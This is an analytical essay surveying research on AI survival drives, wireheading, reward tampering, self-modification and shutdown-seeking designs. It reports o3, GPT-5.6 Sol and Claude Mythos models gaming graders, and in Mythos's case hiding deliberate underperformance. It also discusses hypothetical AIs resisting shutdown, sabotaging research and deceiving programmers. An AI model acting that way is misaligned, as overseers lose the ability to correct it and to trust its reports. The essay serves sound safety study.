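So far the four agents can't die, and they risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the world, where other things can change it. They define a *survival agent*, which gets 1 point at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent has a survival drive in the strict sense, because its only final goal is to keep existing unchanged.

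They find that the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, at least in a simple case where the world can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original program always sets it to 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores its point. Because the two agents get the same scores, they make the same choices if they have the same horizon.

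Ring and Orseau call this an argument rather than a proof. The argument covers an agent that already knows how its world works, but they think it is reasonable to expect a similar result for agents that have to learn, and for real machines under reasonable circumstances.

The result depends heavily on the simpleton getting a reward of 0. If the simpleton also set the box to 1, the reward would continue and the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still got 0, the original would also have no reason to defend its program. But when rewards are positive and being altered brings a reward of 0, an agent with no survival drive acts just like one whose only drive is survival.

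The other agents fare differently once they can die. The goal-seeking agent might first hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it can use the box safely. After reaching its goal, it has no more points to earn. The prediction-seeking agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it must look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself because it must be intact to learn, though being intact isn't enough to satisfy it.

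An agent whose only goal is survival may also be overly cautious, so guarding a reward signal could mean doing very little. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. The agent eventually stops trying that action, even if it has become harmless, and so may miss something that would have helped it survive.

### Valuing the parcels instead of the picture

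Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent build a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility from the state of that model instead of directly from what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy, not whether he sees a picture of happy dogs.

The agent usually can't be sure what state the world is in, so its utility is an expected value over the possible states. Suppose a robot values a delivered parcel at 1 and a lost one at 0. If its model gives a 30 percent chance that a parcel arrived, its utility is 0.3. It could hold a photograph of the delivered parcel in front of its camera, but its model includes its own actions, so it would expect to see the photograph whether or not the parcel had arrived. The probability would stay at 30 percent and its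 utility at 0.3.

This works only if the designers can say what a parcel is before the robot has learned its model. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, images or sounds for the agent to match to something in the model. He accepts that this can't work in a world the designers know nothing about, and that he supports the approach with two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. The description might also match the wrong thing, such as an empty box with the right label.

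*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses the worry that its remedy, a model-based utility function, needs an accurate model. It replies that an agent without one has more basic problems. For example, a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That reply is fair for gross errors, but a model can be good enough to keep a robot out of trouble and still be wrong about what its owner meant by "delivered".

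*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends a related remedy for agents that could rewrite their reward function. Under *current-RF optimization*, the agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. A robot whose current function gives points only for parcels would see no value in switching to one that gives 1,000 points for standing still. This alone doesn't solve the problem of the photograph, because the current function might count it as a parcel.

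Neither remedy removes the reason to stay on, since a robot that cares about real parcels must still be running to deliver them. If wireheading were harmless, curing it would have a drawback, because the machine would go back to pursuing its goal in the world.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that wireheading would be dangerous. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain why using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent reads the number through a camera, and its reward is whatever number the camera records.

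The agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera records. The agent can't tell from this which number determines its reward, so it runs a test. It puts a piece of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The reward is 1, so the number on the box doesn't determine it. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera records.

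The agent keeps acting after the camera sees a 1, because its goal is for the camera to see a 1 forever, and asteroids, cosmic rays or people might interfere. More energy can always reduce that risk a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and build a fortress around its camera. This is the guarding agent from the table, with a very long horizon and a great deal of power.

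In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says the conclusion needs six assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up theories of how its world works, including where reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally and will run a test when the answer is worth having.
3. It has no strong built-in conviction that reward follows the box rather than the camera.
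4. The test risks little reward.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.

Hibbard's remedy targets the third assumption, since his designers describe in advance what the agent should value. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies and their biggest concerns about them, including *myopia* (caring only about the near future) and imitation of people. Myopia would help because the gain from guarding nearly vanished at a discount of 0.5. Cohen's main worry is that many developers won't bother with any remedy. He gives only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by people who ignore or dismiss the problem would violate at least one assumption, and he calls his estimates optimistic.

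The most serious objection is that agents trained on reward may not try to get reward at all. A chess program can earn a very high reward just by trying to win at chess. Cohen agrees about chess but imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. It can do well only by working out what produces reward in each game and doing that. He thinks an agent that learned this habit would find it useful elsewhere too.

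Some of Cohen's critics reply that people learn new games without aiming at reward. Cohen sees little difference between finding out what causes success and finding out what causes reward when reward is the measure of success, but the two differ when cheating is possible. A person may watch the score to learn the rules of a game and still not want to win by editing it. An agent could likewise treat reward as evidence about its task without wanting the reward for its own sake. Cohen has shown that capable agents will often need to understand where reward comes from, but not that they will want to seize it.

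### What trained models do about their graders

Language models trained by reinforcement learning get their reward from a *grader*, usually an automated process that scores their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models follow the grader's preferences when these conflict with their developers' preferences. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences, then compared how the copies behaved.

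In one task, a model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Further training had made the model's behavior depend more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

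In other cases that Højmark and colleagues review, models went beyond wanting a grader's approval and came closer to taking over the grader. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it. In a test by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

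The Mythos case fits poorly with the Lebowski theorem. The model could have taken a perfect score but accepted a lower one to avoid being caught, which looks more like guarding its score than idling. But this was one episode in one task, and it doesn't show whether the model wanted the score for its own sake.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that pursuing a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once a system is capable enough. The paper notes that most known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a flawed objective but produces unwanted results, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective, but it argues that this won't last. The argument concerns objectives that misstate what people want, so it applies even to a machine that never changes its own reward signal.

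Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, though their test can't separate the two. The difference would matter when no grader is present. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it, but it could still have a reason to keep running. If a model wanted nothing except approval, it could no longer earn any, and it would have no reason to continue or to stop unless it expected a grader to return.

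## Self-improvement, changing goals and replacement by a successor

An agent that can rewrite its reward may also be able to rewrite the rest of its program, or to build a better machine to take over its work. Suppose the delivery robot writes a faster program with the same goal, starts it and deletes the old one. This counts as self-shutdown because the old program ended by its own choice, even though the robot's owner notices only faster deliveries.

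### Program, goal and work

When an agent replaces itself, its program, goal or work can survive without the others. The program survives if the same code still runs somewhere. The goal survives if some running system still pursues it. The work survives if a person or system still produces the same results.

| Event | Program | Goal | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves its program into a new body | survives | survives | survives |
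| A faster program with the same goal replaces it | ends | survives | survives |
| A fault makes the robot want bottle caps instead | mostly survives | ends | ends |
| A courier who only wants the fee takes over | ends | ends | survives |

An agent whose goal is for parcels to arrive, whoever delivers them, loses nothing when a faster program with the same goal replaces it. A human courier may also meet that goal, as long as someone keeps paying him. The survival agent that Ring and Orseau defined scores only while its original program is unchanged, so it would reject even a successor that delivered ten times as many parcels.

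Whether an AI would let a better successor replace it depends largely on how its goal is worded. A robot whose goal counts only "the parcels that I deliver" gains nothing from a successor unless it counts the successor as "I". Salib expects goals of this kind to be typical. A robot that earned a reward whenever anyone in the world delivered a parcel would learn very little, so trainers reward it for its own deliveries. If it comes to want what they rewarded, it has an instrumental reason to keep its own program running even when a better machine is available.

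### When replacement pays

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it carries on. A successor would achieve 100 if it keeps the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and only one of them can run. If *q* is the chance that the successor keeps the goal, replacement pays when

100 × *q* > 10,

which means whenever *q* is above 10 percent. At 20 percent the agent expects 20 units from its successor, so it ends its own program even though the successor will probably want something else.

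The threshold moves if we change the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Condition | Replacement pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100*q* > 10 | 10% |
| A successor with the wrong goal does 50 units of damage | 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 10 | 40% |
| The agent has a survival drive worth 20 | 100*q* > 10 + 20 | 30% |
| After half of all failures, a backup restores the old agent | 100*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 10 | about 5% |
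| People will probably switch the present agent off, so it expects only 1 | 100*q* > 1 | 1% |

If both machines can run at the same time, the agent can continue its own work, or stay on for a while to check that the successor has the right goal.

Suppose the gamble can be repeated, with each new version able to build another that is ten times as capable and has a 50 percent chance of keeping the goal. Each replacement multiplies the expected result by five, so an agent that maximises expected value accepts every time. After ten rounds the expected result is almost 98 million units, but the chance that the original goal survives is only 1 in 1,024, even though the agent made the best choice by its own standard at every step. Improvements this large can't continue forever, and at the same odds the agent would decline once a new version is less than twice as capable as the old one.

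### Salib's argument against self-improvement

Salib argues that a rational AI would see replacement as too dangerous. People fear very capable AI for three reasons: it could have almost any goal, most goals would give it a reason to seize resources and protect itself, and it is hard to give it the goal its builders intend. An AI that builds a better AI faces the same three problems. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system begins to take apart the hardware its maker runs on.

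The AI could give the successor its own goal instead. If that goal is "paperclips that I make", the successor would be a competitor. The AI could avoid this by connecting both versions to the same *objective function*, the formula that scores them in training. But a trained system's goal isn't always what its formula rewards. Salib describes an agent that was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarcer than chests. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

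A paperclip-making AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same formula could discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would score better on the formula but fail to carry on the original AI's goal of bending metal. To pass on its real goal, the AI would have to find that goal among its own billions of parameters, a problem human researchers also face.

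Salib next claims that an AI able to improve itself would probably recognise this danger. In his account, the AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and making sure that a successor keeps its goal.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| improve, see the risk, keep the goal | improves itself, then pauses |
| improve, keep the goal, see the risk | improves itself without a pause |
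| see the risk, improve, keep the goal | waits until it can keep its goal |
| see the risk, keep the goal, improve | waits until it can do both |
| keep the goal, see the risk, improve | improves itself as soon as it can |
| keep the goal, improve, see the risk | improves itself as soon as it can |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities tend to come first. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can improve the best systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee those systems' goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs are roughly as capable as people, if the AIs can influence it.

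The last step in Salib's argument concerns competition, since an AI that would rather wait might improve itself anyway for fear that a rival will. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do, because there would be only a few of them at first and they could perhaps show one another their code. They might also sabotage human research with bad data or bugs to stop people from building something better, partly because people tend to stop running old models once better ones exist.

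An AI that followed this reasoning would keep its present program even without a survival drive, because it couldn't trust any replacement. Salib adds in a footnote that if a successor fully shared its creator's highest priorities, the creator "might accept replacement gladly".

### Objections to Salib

Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted online pointed out that many improvements barely affect an AI's goal. An AI could buy faster processors, build narrow tools, or run copies of itself that it deletes after a single task. If it could double its speed with a 99 percent chance of keeping its goal, it would expect 19.8 units in the example above instead of 10. Salib replies in the paper that people might notice an AI building its own chip factory, and that even a large increase in speed could change its priorities, as it probably would for a copy of a human brain. This reply is reasonable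 for very large changes, but it gives an AI little reason to refuse a modest upgrade.

Other readers objected that waiting is also dangerous. An AI that expects people to delete it has little to lose by building a risky successor, which is why the threshold fell to 1 percent in the last row of the earlier table. Salib's remark about old models strengthens this objection, because an AI that declines to improve itself may soon be obsolete.

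Another objection is that caution might hold back the wrong systems. It may be easier to check that a successor still aims to make paperclips than that it still has a complicated set of human values. A paperclip maker could then go ahead with a successor while an AI that cared about people hesitated. One reader doubted that simple goals are much easier to pass on, and the question remains unsettled.

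An AI could also test each change and restore a backup if something went wrong. That works only if something other than the new version decides whether to restore it, because a version whose goal has changed has no reason to bring back the old one. An AI might also try an improvement without thinking any of this through, much as human developers do.

People could also bypass an AI's caution. Salib accepts that they might improve AI using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger. His argument covers only AIs that act on goals of their own.

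### How a Gödel machine decides on a rewrite

A more careful agent could make only the changes it can prove are improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program designed to work this way. It starts with axioms, or statements assumed to be true, about its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function. Its *proof searcher* tries combinations of a new program and a proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the new program would increase expected utility, the machine switches.

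The proof must also show that switching now is better than searching for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available overall, and that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

The machine places no special value on any part of itself. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), it may rewrite itself in a way that destroys its proof searcher if it has proved that doing so is optimal. By the same rule, it would switch itself off if it could prove that being off had the highest expected utility.

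The proof only has to show that expected utility goes up, not that the goal will survive. So in the earlier example, a machine would go ahead if it could prove that its successor had an 11 percent chance of keeping the goal. A proof also doesn't correct a badly chosen utility function. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's method would not stop an agent from using the delusion box to fake its observations.

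An agent also faces a logical obstacle when it evaluates a successor. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent therefore can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves from the same axioms will be true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that if the agent's method of reasoning about successors is too powerful, it can become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad rewrites, while if the method is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report that later work by Garrabrant on reasoning without complete logical knowledge avoids this obstacle.

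### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, invented a test of whether an agent would change itself to its own detriment. In the version described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can take an action that brings it more reward than anything else it could do, but it must change itself so that it can never again do anything except one default action.

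Suppose the agent earns 0.5 at every step, which is worth 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The gambit would give it 1 at every step forever, which is worth 10. A utility maximiser accepts, because it values being able to choose only as a means to more utility, and it has no use for choices after the gambit. If accepting a false offer would leave it with nothing, it accepts when it is more than 50 percent sure that the offer is real.

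After the gambit, the machine is still on, but the agent that made plans is gone. An agent that wants parcels delivered would accept the same offer only if it led to more deliveries. An agent that would give up its whole ability to act in exchange for enough of what it wants doesn't treat self-protection as an end in itself.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent would change what it wants. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum value to everything. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways:

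- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because its future self will rate everything as perfect.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later actions as if it could never change. It is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account how a changed version would act. It leaves the bug alone, because a version that was satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

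The hedonistic agent may become indifferent to shutdown. Everitt and his co-authors say that in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its inflated utility, while in more benign cases it doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. They don't specify which conditions lead to each result. As with wireheading, the result presumably depends on the value the new utility function assigns to the time after shutdown.

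The ignorant agent can shut itself down without any reason. It predicts that it will go on acting as before whether or not it damages its own circuits, so it gives both futures the same value. Everitt and his co-authors count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer as a case of self-modification. A rover might do this because its model doesn't connect the crash with its later ability to act. More intelligence would make this less likely, provided the agent also used what it knew about itself to evaluate its plans.

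"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) calls an agent realistic if it predicts how changing itself would affect its future behavior and judges the results by its current goal. The paper's main theorem shows that a realistic agent that starts out optimal makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time. This supports Omohundro's claim that rational agents protect their goals, but only for agents that evaluate the future this way. A realistic agent with a wrong goal will also resist its operators' attempts to correct it.

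The theorem assumes perfect rationality. A real agent would sometimes misjudge a rewrite, and each flawed version would then judge the next rewrite. If every rewrite had a 99 percent chance of keeping the goal, the goal would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites.

### Whether a more intelligent agent would find its goal pointless

Some people expect that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips will abandon that goal once it is intelligent enough to reflect on it and see that it is pointless.

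The standard reply goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1738 that reason is the slave of passion and that we can never derive a passion by reasoning alone. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* applies a similar idea to machines, holding that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their review that a highly intelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips or compute digits of π will use its intelligence to make or compute more of them, rather than decide that the goal is stupid and take up art.

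An agent needs some standard by which to judge its goal pointless. If that standard is the number of paperclips, making paperclips is the most worthwhile thing it can do. If the standard is whether anyone benefits, the agent already wanted people to benefit and has a reason to help them. A lawyer who gives up her career because it seems meaningless usually cares more about something else, but an agent with only one goal has nothing else to care about.

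Designers might instead tell a machine to do whatever is truly worthwhile and leave it to work out what that is. Suppose it becomes 99 percent sure that nothing is worthwhile. If that is right, every option is worth 0, including being off, so this possibility gives the machine no reason to prefer any of them. Its choice therefore depends on the 1 percent chance that something is worthwhile. If the machine thinks curing diseases might be worthwhile, it cures diseases. Even if it became completely certain that nothing mattered, it would only be indifferent to shutdown.

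Hume's argument is about what reasoning can do, so it doesn't rule out a goal changing by accident. Some people think it's impossible for a *seed AI*, a machine that starts small and repeatedly improves itself, to keep its goal forever. They argue that nobody can reliably give values to something more intelligent than themselves, because it could hide what it wants or get around whatever protects the old values. They also argue that small changes might build up unnoticed, as mutations do, since mammals don't have the values of fish and people today don't live by Stone Age values.

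These examples don't prove that every safeguard must fail, because a self-improving agent could inspect each new version before running it, whereas fish didn't design mammals or check what they would want. Still, the agent that collected useless keys shows that training can produce the wrong goal even when the designers choose the training formula. The perpetual motion argument is therefore a good reason to expect some drift in goals.

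If a machine foresaw that improving itself would change its goal, it might stop improving itself, but it could keep working in its current form. If it didn't foresee the change, it would end up with a different goal, and most goals about the future give an agent a reason to keep running. The change would lead the machine to shut itself down only if being off served the new goal better.

### An agent that might change back

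An agent may also change its goal deliberately. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe from shutdown. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier to read so that people can see the change is real.

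Suppose the AI's goal is to make paperclips. If it keeps that goal, it has a 10 percent chance of staying on, and would make 1,000 paperclips if it did. If it changes its goal, it has a 90 percent chance of staying on, and would then make 500. The expected number of paperclips is 100 if it keeps its goal and 450 if it changes it, so changing is the better choice judged by the old goal.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The AI must expect the change to be an improvement by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its utility function. But they suggest that intense competition could push many AIs towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving among rivals. If so,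 AIs built without a survival drive might develop something close to one because it helped them in bargaining and conflict.

They see such cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. These cases don't affect a weaker form, which holds that each combination is possible in some environment. They also mention Bostrom's own exception, a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid.

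Later in the story, the AI is powerful enough to do as it likes, and it now cares about humanity as well as paperclips. It knows that its earlier self would have preferred to fool people and return to its old goal at this point. That earlier self might have hidden a mechanism to restore the goal and planted false memories to cover it up. The AI searches its own code for such a mechanism and briefly considers destroying itself in case there is one.

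Suppose it values the future at 100 if it stays on and keeps its new goal, at 60 if it is off, and at −1,000 if it changes back and turns everyone into paperclips. If *p* is the chance of changing back, staying on is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

This is less than 60 when *p* is above about 3.6 percent. In the story, the AI decides the odds are too low to justify destroying itself and stays on. But if it could build a successor that had the new goal and that it trusted to be free of hidden code, shutting down would be worth nearly 100, and a much smaller risk of changing back would be enough to make it shut down.

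## Agents designed to want shutdown, or not to mind it

The AI in Miller and colleagues' story considered destroying itself. Designers could also deliberately make an agent prefer being off. Carey's working robots had this preference by mistake. Martin and colleagues thought it might work as a safety device.

Giving an agent only negative rewards is a kind of *tripwire*, a mechanism that stops a system once it becomes dangerous. Designers normally have to specify the condition that sets off a tripwire, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might get around it. An agent whose rewards are always negative needs no such condition because it prefers being off from the start. It should shut itself down as soon as it is competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence.

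Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it stays on, and it needs ten steps to reach its off switch. It could instead spend three steps improving itself and then reach the switch in two, losing 5 points instead of 10. It would accept that upgrade but refuse a second one that took three more steps and saved only one. So the agent improves itself only as much as that helps it switch itself off, which could be a lot if the switch is very hard to reach. Martin and colleagues also warn that an agent that seeks its own end is itself dangerous, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to do so.

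### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. If this AI could reach its off switch, it would press it at once and do no work, so something must keep the switch out of reach, ideally until the AI develops a dangerous ability. For example, operators could lock the switch in a digital safe and promise to open it once the AI has done enough work. An AI that can't break into the safe does the work because that is its best way to reach the switch. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off.

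Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for this design:

1. Shutdown is easier to define and to reward than a goal such as human flourishing.
2. An agent that wants to shut down has less reason to gather resources or keep checking its work.
3. The goal acts as a tripwire, because a dangerous ability leads to shutdown.

Shutdown could be defined simply as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. Trainers could then put an off button in the training environment and give the AI a large reward for pressing it. But Goldstein and Robinson admit that the AI might come to value the button instead of the shutdown. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. It might also come to want as many shutdowns as possible, which would require somebody to keep switching it back on.

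Goldstein and Robinson had earlier posted a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* online, where a commenter who goes by Gwern raised a related problem. Gwern predicted that a general-purpose model would learn to press the shutdown button only in the training world that rewarded pressing it, and would not look for off switches elsewhere. The reply was that newer agents built around language models can take their goal as an instruction in English. That makes the goal easier to state, but the model's earlier training still affects how it follows the instruction.

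The second advantage is that a goal of shutting down avoids the endless checking that Bostrom expected of an agent asked to make 32 paperclips. Once the agent has shut down, it can't check anything. Before then, it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking must exist.

The AI must therefore take all its precautions before it shuts down, and some could be drastic. A commenter on the draft pointed out that people might switch the AI back on, so it might first permanently disempower humanity to prevent this. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block such an attempt, and that simply shutting down is more reliable.

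If people have a 5 percent chance of reviving the AI, preventing this adds at most 5 percentage points to its chance of staying off. The attempt is a mistake if it has more than a 5 percent chance of leaving the AI unable to shut down. The reply is therefore convincing for an AI that people can still resist, but not for one so powerful that the attempt carries almost no risk. The risk may also be smaller than it looks, because people usually respond to a rebellious machine by switching it off.

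The tripwire saves operators from watching constantly for dangerous abilities, since they can infer from the AI's shutdown that it has one. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the tripwire gives the AI a special reason to acquire these abilities, which are useful for most goals, and they expect this AI to use them only to shut down. But an AI that learns to manipulate people before it learns to hack may not need to open the safe to get shut down.

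### Provoking people into pressing the switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already warned that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would switch it off. A commenter on the draft explained why such an agent would be harder to deter than most. An AI that threatened people to get money for a staples factory would risk being shut down, which would stop it from making staples, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI that was demanding to be shut down.

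In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson wrote that if the AI succeeded in manipulating people, the only result would be a shutdown, after which people could start again. That overlooks any harm the AI does before the shutdown. In the published version, they treat manipulation as a design problem and suggest a *slow shutdown*, in which operators cut the AI's computing power until it is still on but can do almost nothing.

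Suppose a full shutdown is worth 1 to the AI. Honest work gives it a 60 percent chance of one and misbehaving gives it a 95 percent chance, so it misbehaves. If misbehaving led only to a slow shutdown worth 0.5, misbehaving would be worth 0.475 and honest work would still be worth 0.6, so the AI would do better to work. This holds only if operators can weaken the AI quickly and don't give in and switch it off completely.

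The draft also proposed a "happy" shutdown that the AI wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid, so that operators could threaten a misbehaving AI with the sad one. But an AI that wants to avoid the sad shutdown has a reason to resist it, which is the problem the design was supposed to remove.

Another option is to use shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and to give AIs other goals once the methods have proved safe. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the deployed AIs would then have no tripwire.

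### Copies and successors

An AI that wants to shut itself down also needs to know what counts as itself. A language model can run as many copies at once, and people can retrain it or combine it with other models. Gwern asked which of these the AI would have to stop. It could leave other copies running if it defined itself narrowly. Goldstein and Robinson note that with a very broad definition, it might try to destroy the world to make sure nothing like it remained.

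The AI might also build helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to avoid this, because a badly designed helper would be as unpredictable for the AI as for people. A commenter replied that the AI needs to control a helper only until the AI itself shuts down. Suppose people agree to switch the AI off once it has built them a research assistant. The AI can control the assistant until then, and what the assistant does later doesn't affect the AI's goal. This objection seems right to me. Tyler found the same difficulty with agents that stop caring about the world on a fixed date.

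Selection could also undo the design. Gwern argued that when models produce new models, the versions that don't want to shut down will tend to outlast the ones that do.

### A safety valve with two goals

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an AI whose primary goal is to shut down. If it can't, it pursues its secondary goal, which is to do the task that people set it. Designers would contain the AI so that any ability they consider dangerous gives it a quick way to the off switch.

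Designers need to weight the goals of shutdown and useful work carefully. If shutdown had absolute priority, the AI would keep looking for the switch as long as it saw any chance of reaching it. Conitzer thinks designers can make it give up after a short while. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 and an hour of useful work is worth 1. An hour's search with a 5 percent chance of success is worth 5, so the AI searches. Once the chance drops to half a percent, the search is worth 0.5, so the AI works instead.

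The goal must also include pressing the switch quickly. Otherwise, an AI that has reached the switch would do better to finish its work before pressing it. Conitzer worries that a model trained to complete every objective might delay even if instructed to hurry, and might make major changes to the world in the meantime.

He sketches a proof that people using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on an assumption with four parts. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there must be a lower combination such that:

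1. an AI with at least the lower abilities can get to the off switch;
2. people will test an AI that falls between the two combinations before they try stronger ones;
3. that AI will immediately choose to shut itself down;
4. people will then stop building stronger AIs.

A single scale of ability can illustrate the proof. Suppose an AI can reach its off switch at 50 and becomes dangerous at 80, and developers plan to build AIs at 40, then 60, then 90. The AI at 60 shuts itself down, so they never build the one at 90. If they jump straight from 40 to 90, they get no warning. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that they won't make such a jump, and Conitzer presents it mainly to show how much has to go right.

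He has doubts about the third part. An AI that wants only to be off might blow up the world to turn itself off, while one that wants only to press the button might find a way to press it and stay on. He suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI wants to shut down by pressing the button. The AI might still try to make sure its shutdown succeeds, for example by first creating other powerful AIs to confirm it. It might also delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs shut down, if it took its own helpfulness as evidence that they would help it too.

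The fourth part depends on what people do after the AI shuts itself down. A company could restart it each time with the switch slightly harder to reach. Conitzer says this would make the safeguard pointless unless people first studied what had gone wrong, and he fears an arms race between developers willing to take larger and larger risks.

On the same scale, a company might move the switch from 50 to 65 and then to 85. An AI at 82 would then be dangerous and unable to reach the switch, but it would still want to shut down, so it would have a reason to use its dangerous abilities to find another way. Each change that makes the AI more useful also makes its wish to shut down more dangerous.

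The safeguard could also take effect too late. An AI might work for years and reach the switch only after people had come to depend on it. Conitzer suggests giving the AI routes to the switch that it will find either immediately or never. He proposes using the shutdown goal alongside other safety methods, and warns that it shouldn't give developers false confidence.

### What an agent without a survival drive still wants

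Designers could instead try to make an agent that doesn't mind shutdown. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a preprint by a single author, argues that self-preservation is the root of several dangerous kinds of behaviour, including deception and resistance to shutdown. Mao's remedy is an agent that places no value on its own continuation. If U is the agent's utility and G is how well it achieves its final goal, the definition requires that

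U(on) − U(off) = G(on) − G(off).

An agent that only wants paperclips meets this definition. Suppose it expects 1,000 paperclips if it stays on and 100 if it shuts down. Its utility is the number of paperclips, so both sides equal 900. If the two states must contain the same number of paperclips, both sides equal 0, and the agent still meets the definition. An agent with a survival drive worth 50 paperclips fails, because the left-hand side is 950. The definition therefore requires only that *s*, the value of a survival drive, be zero.

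The paperclip agent would still lose 900 paperclips by shutting down, so it has a strong reason to stay on. Mao partly accepts this. In one of the preprint's examples, an AI that wants to preserve human knowledge may resist an unjustified shutdown because it can serve that goal better if it keeps running.

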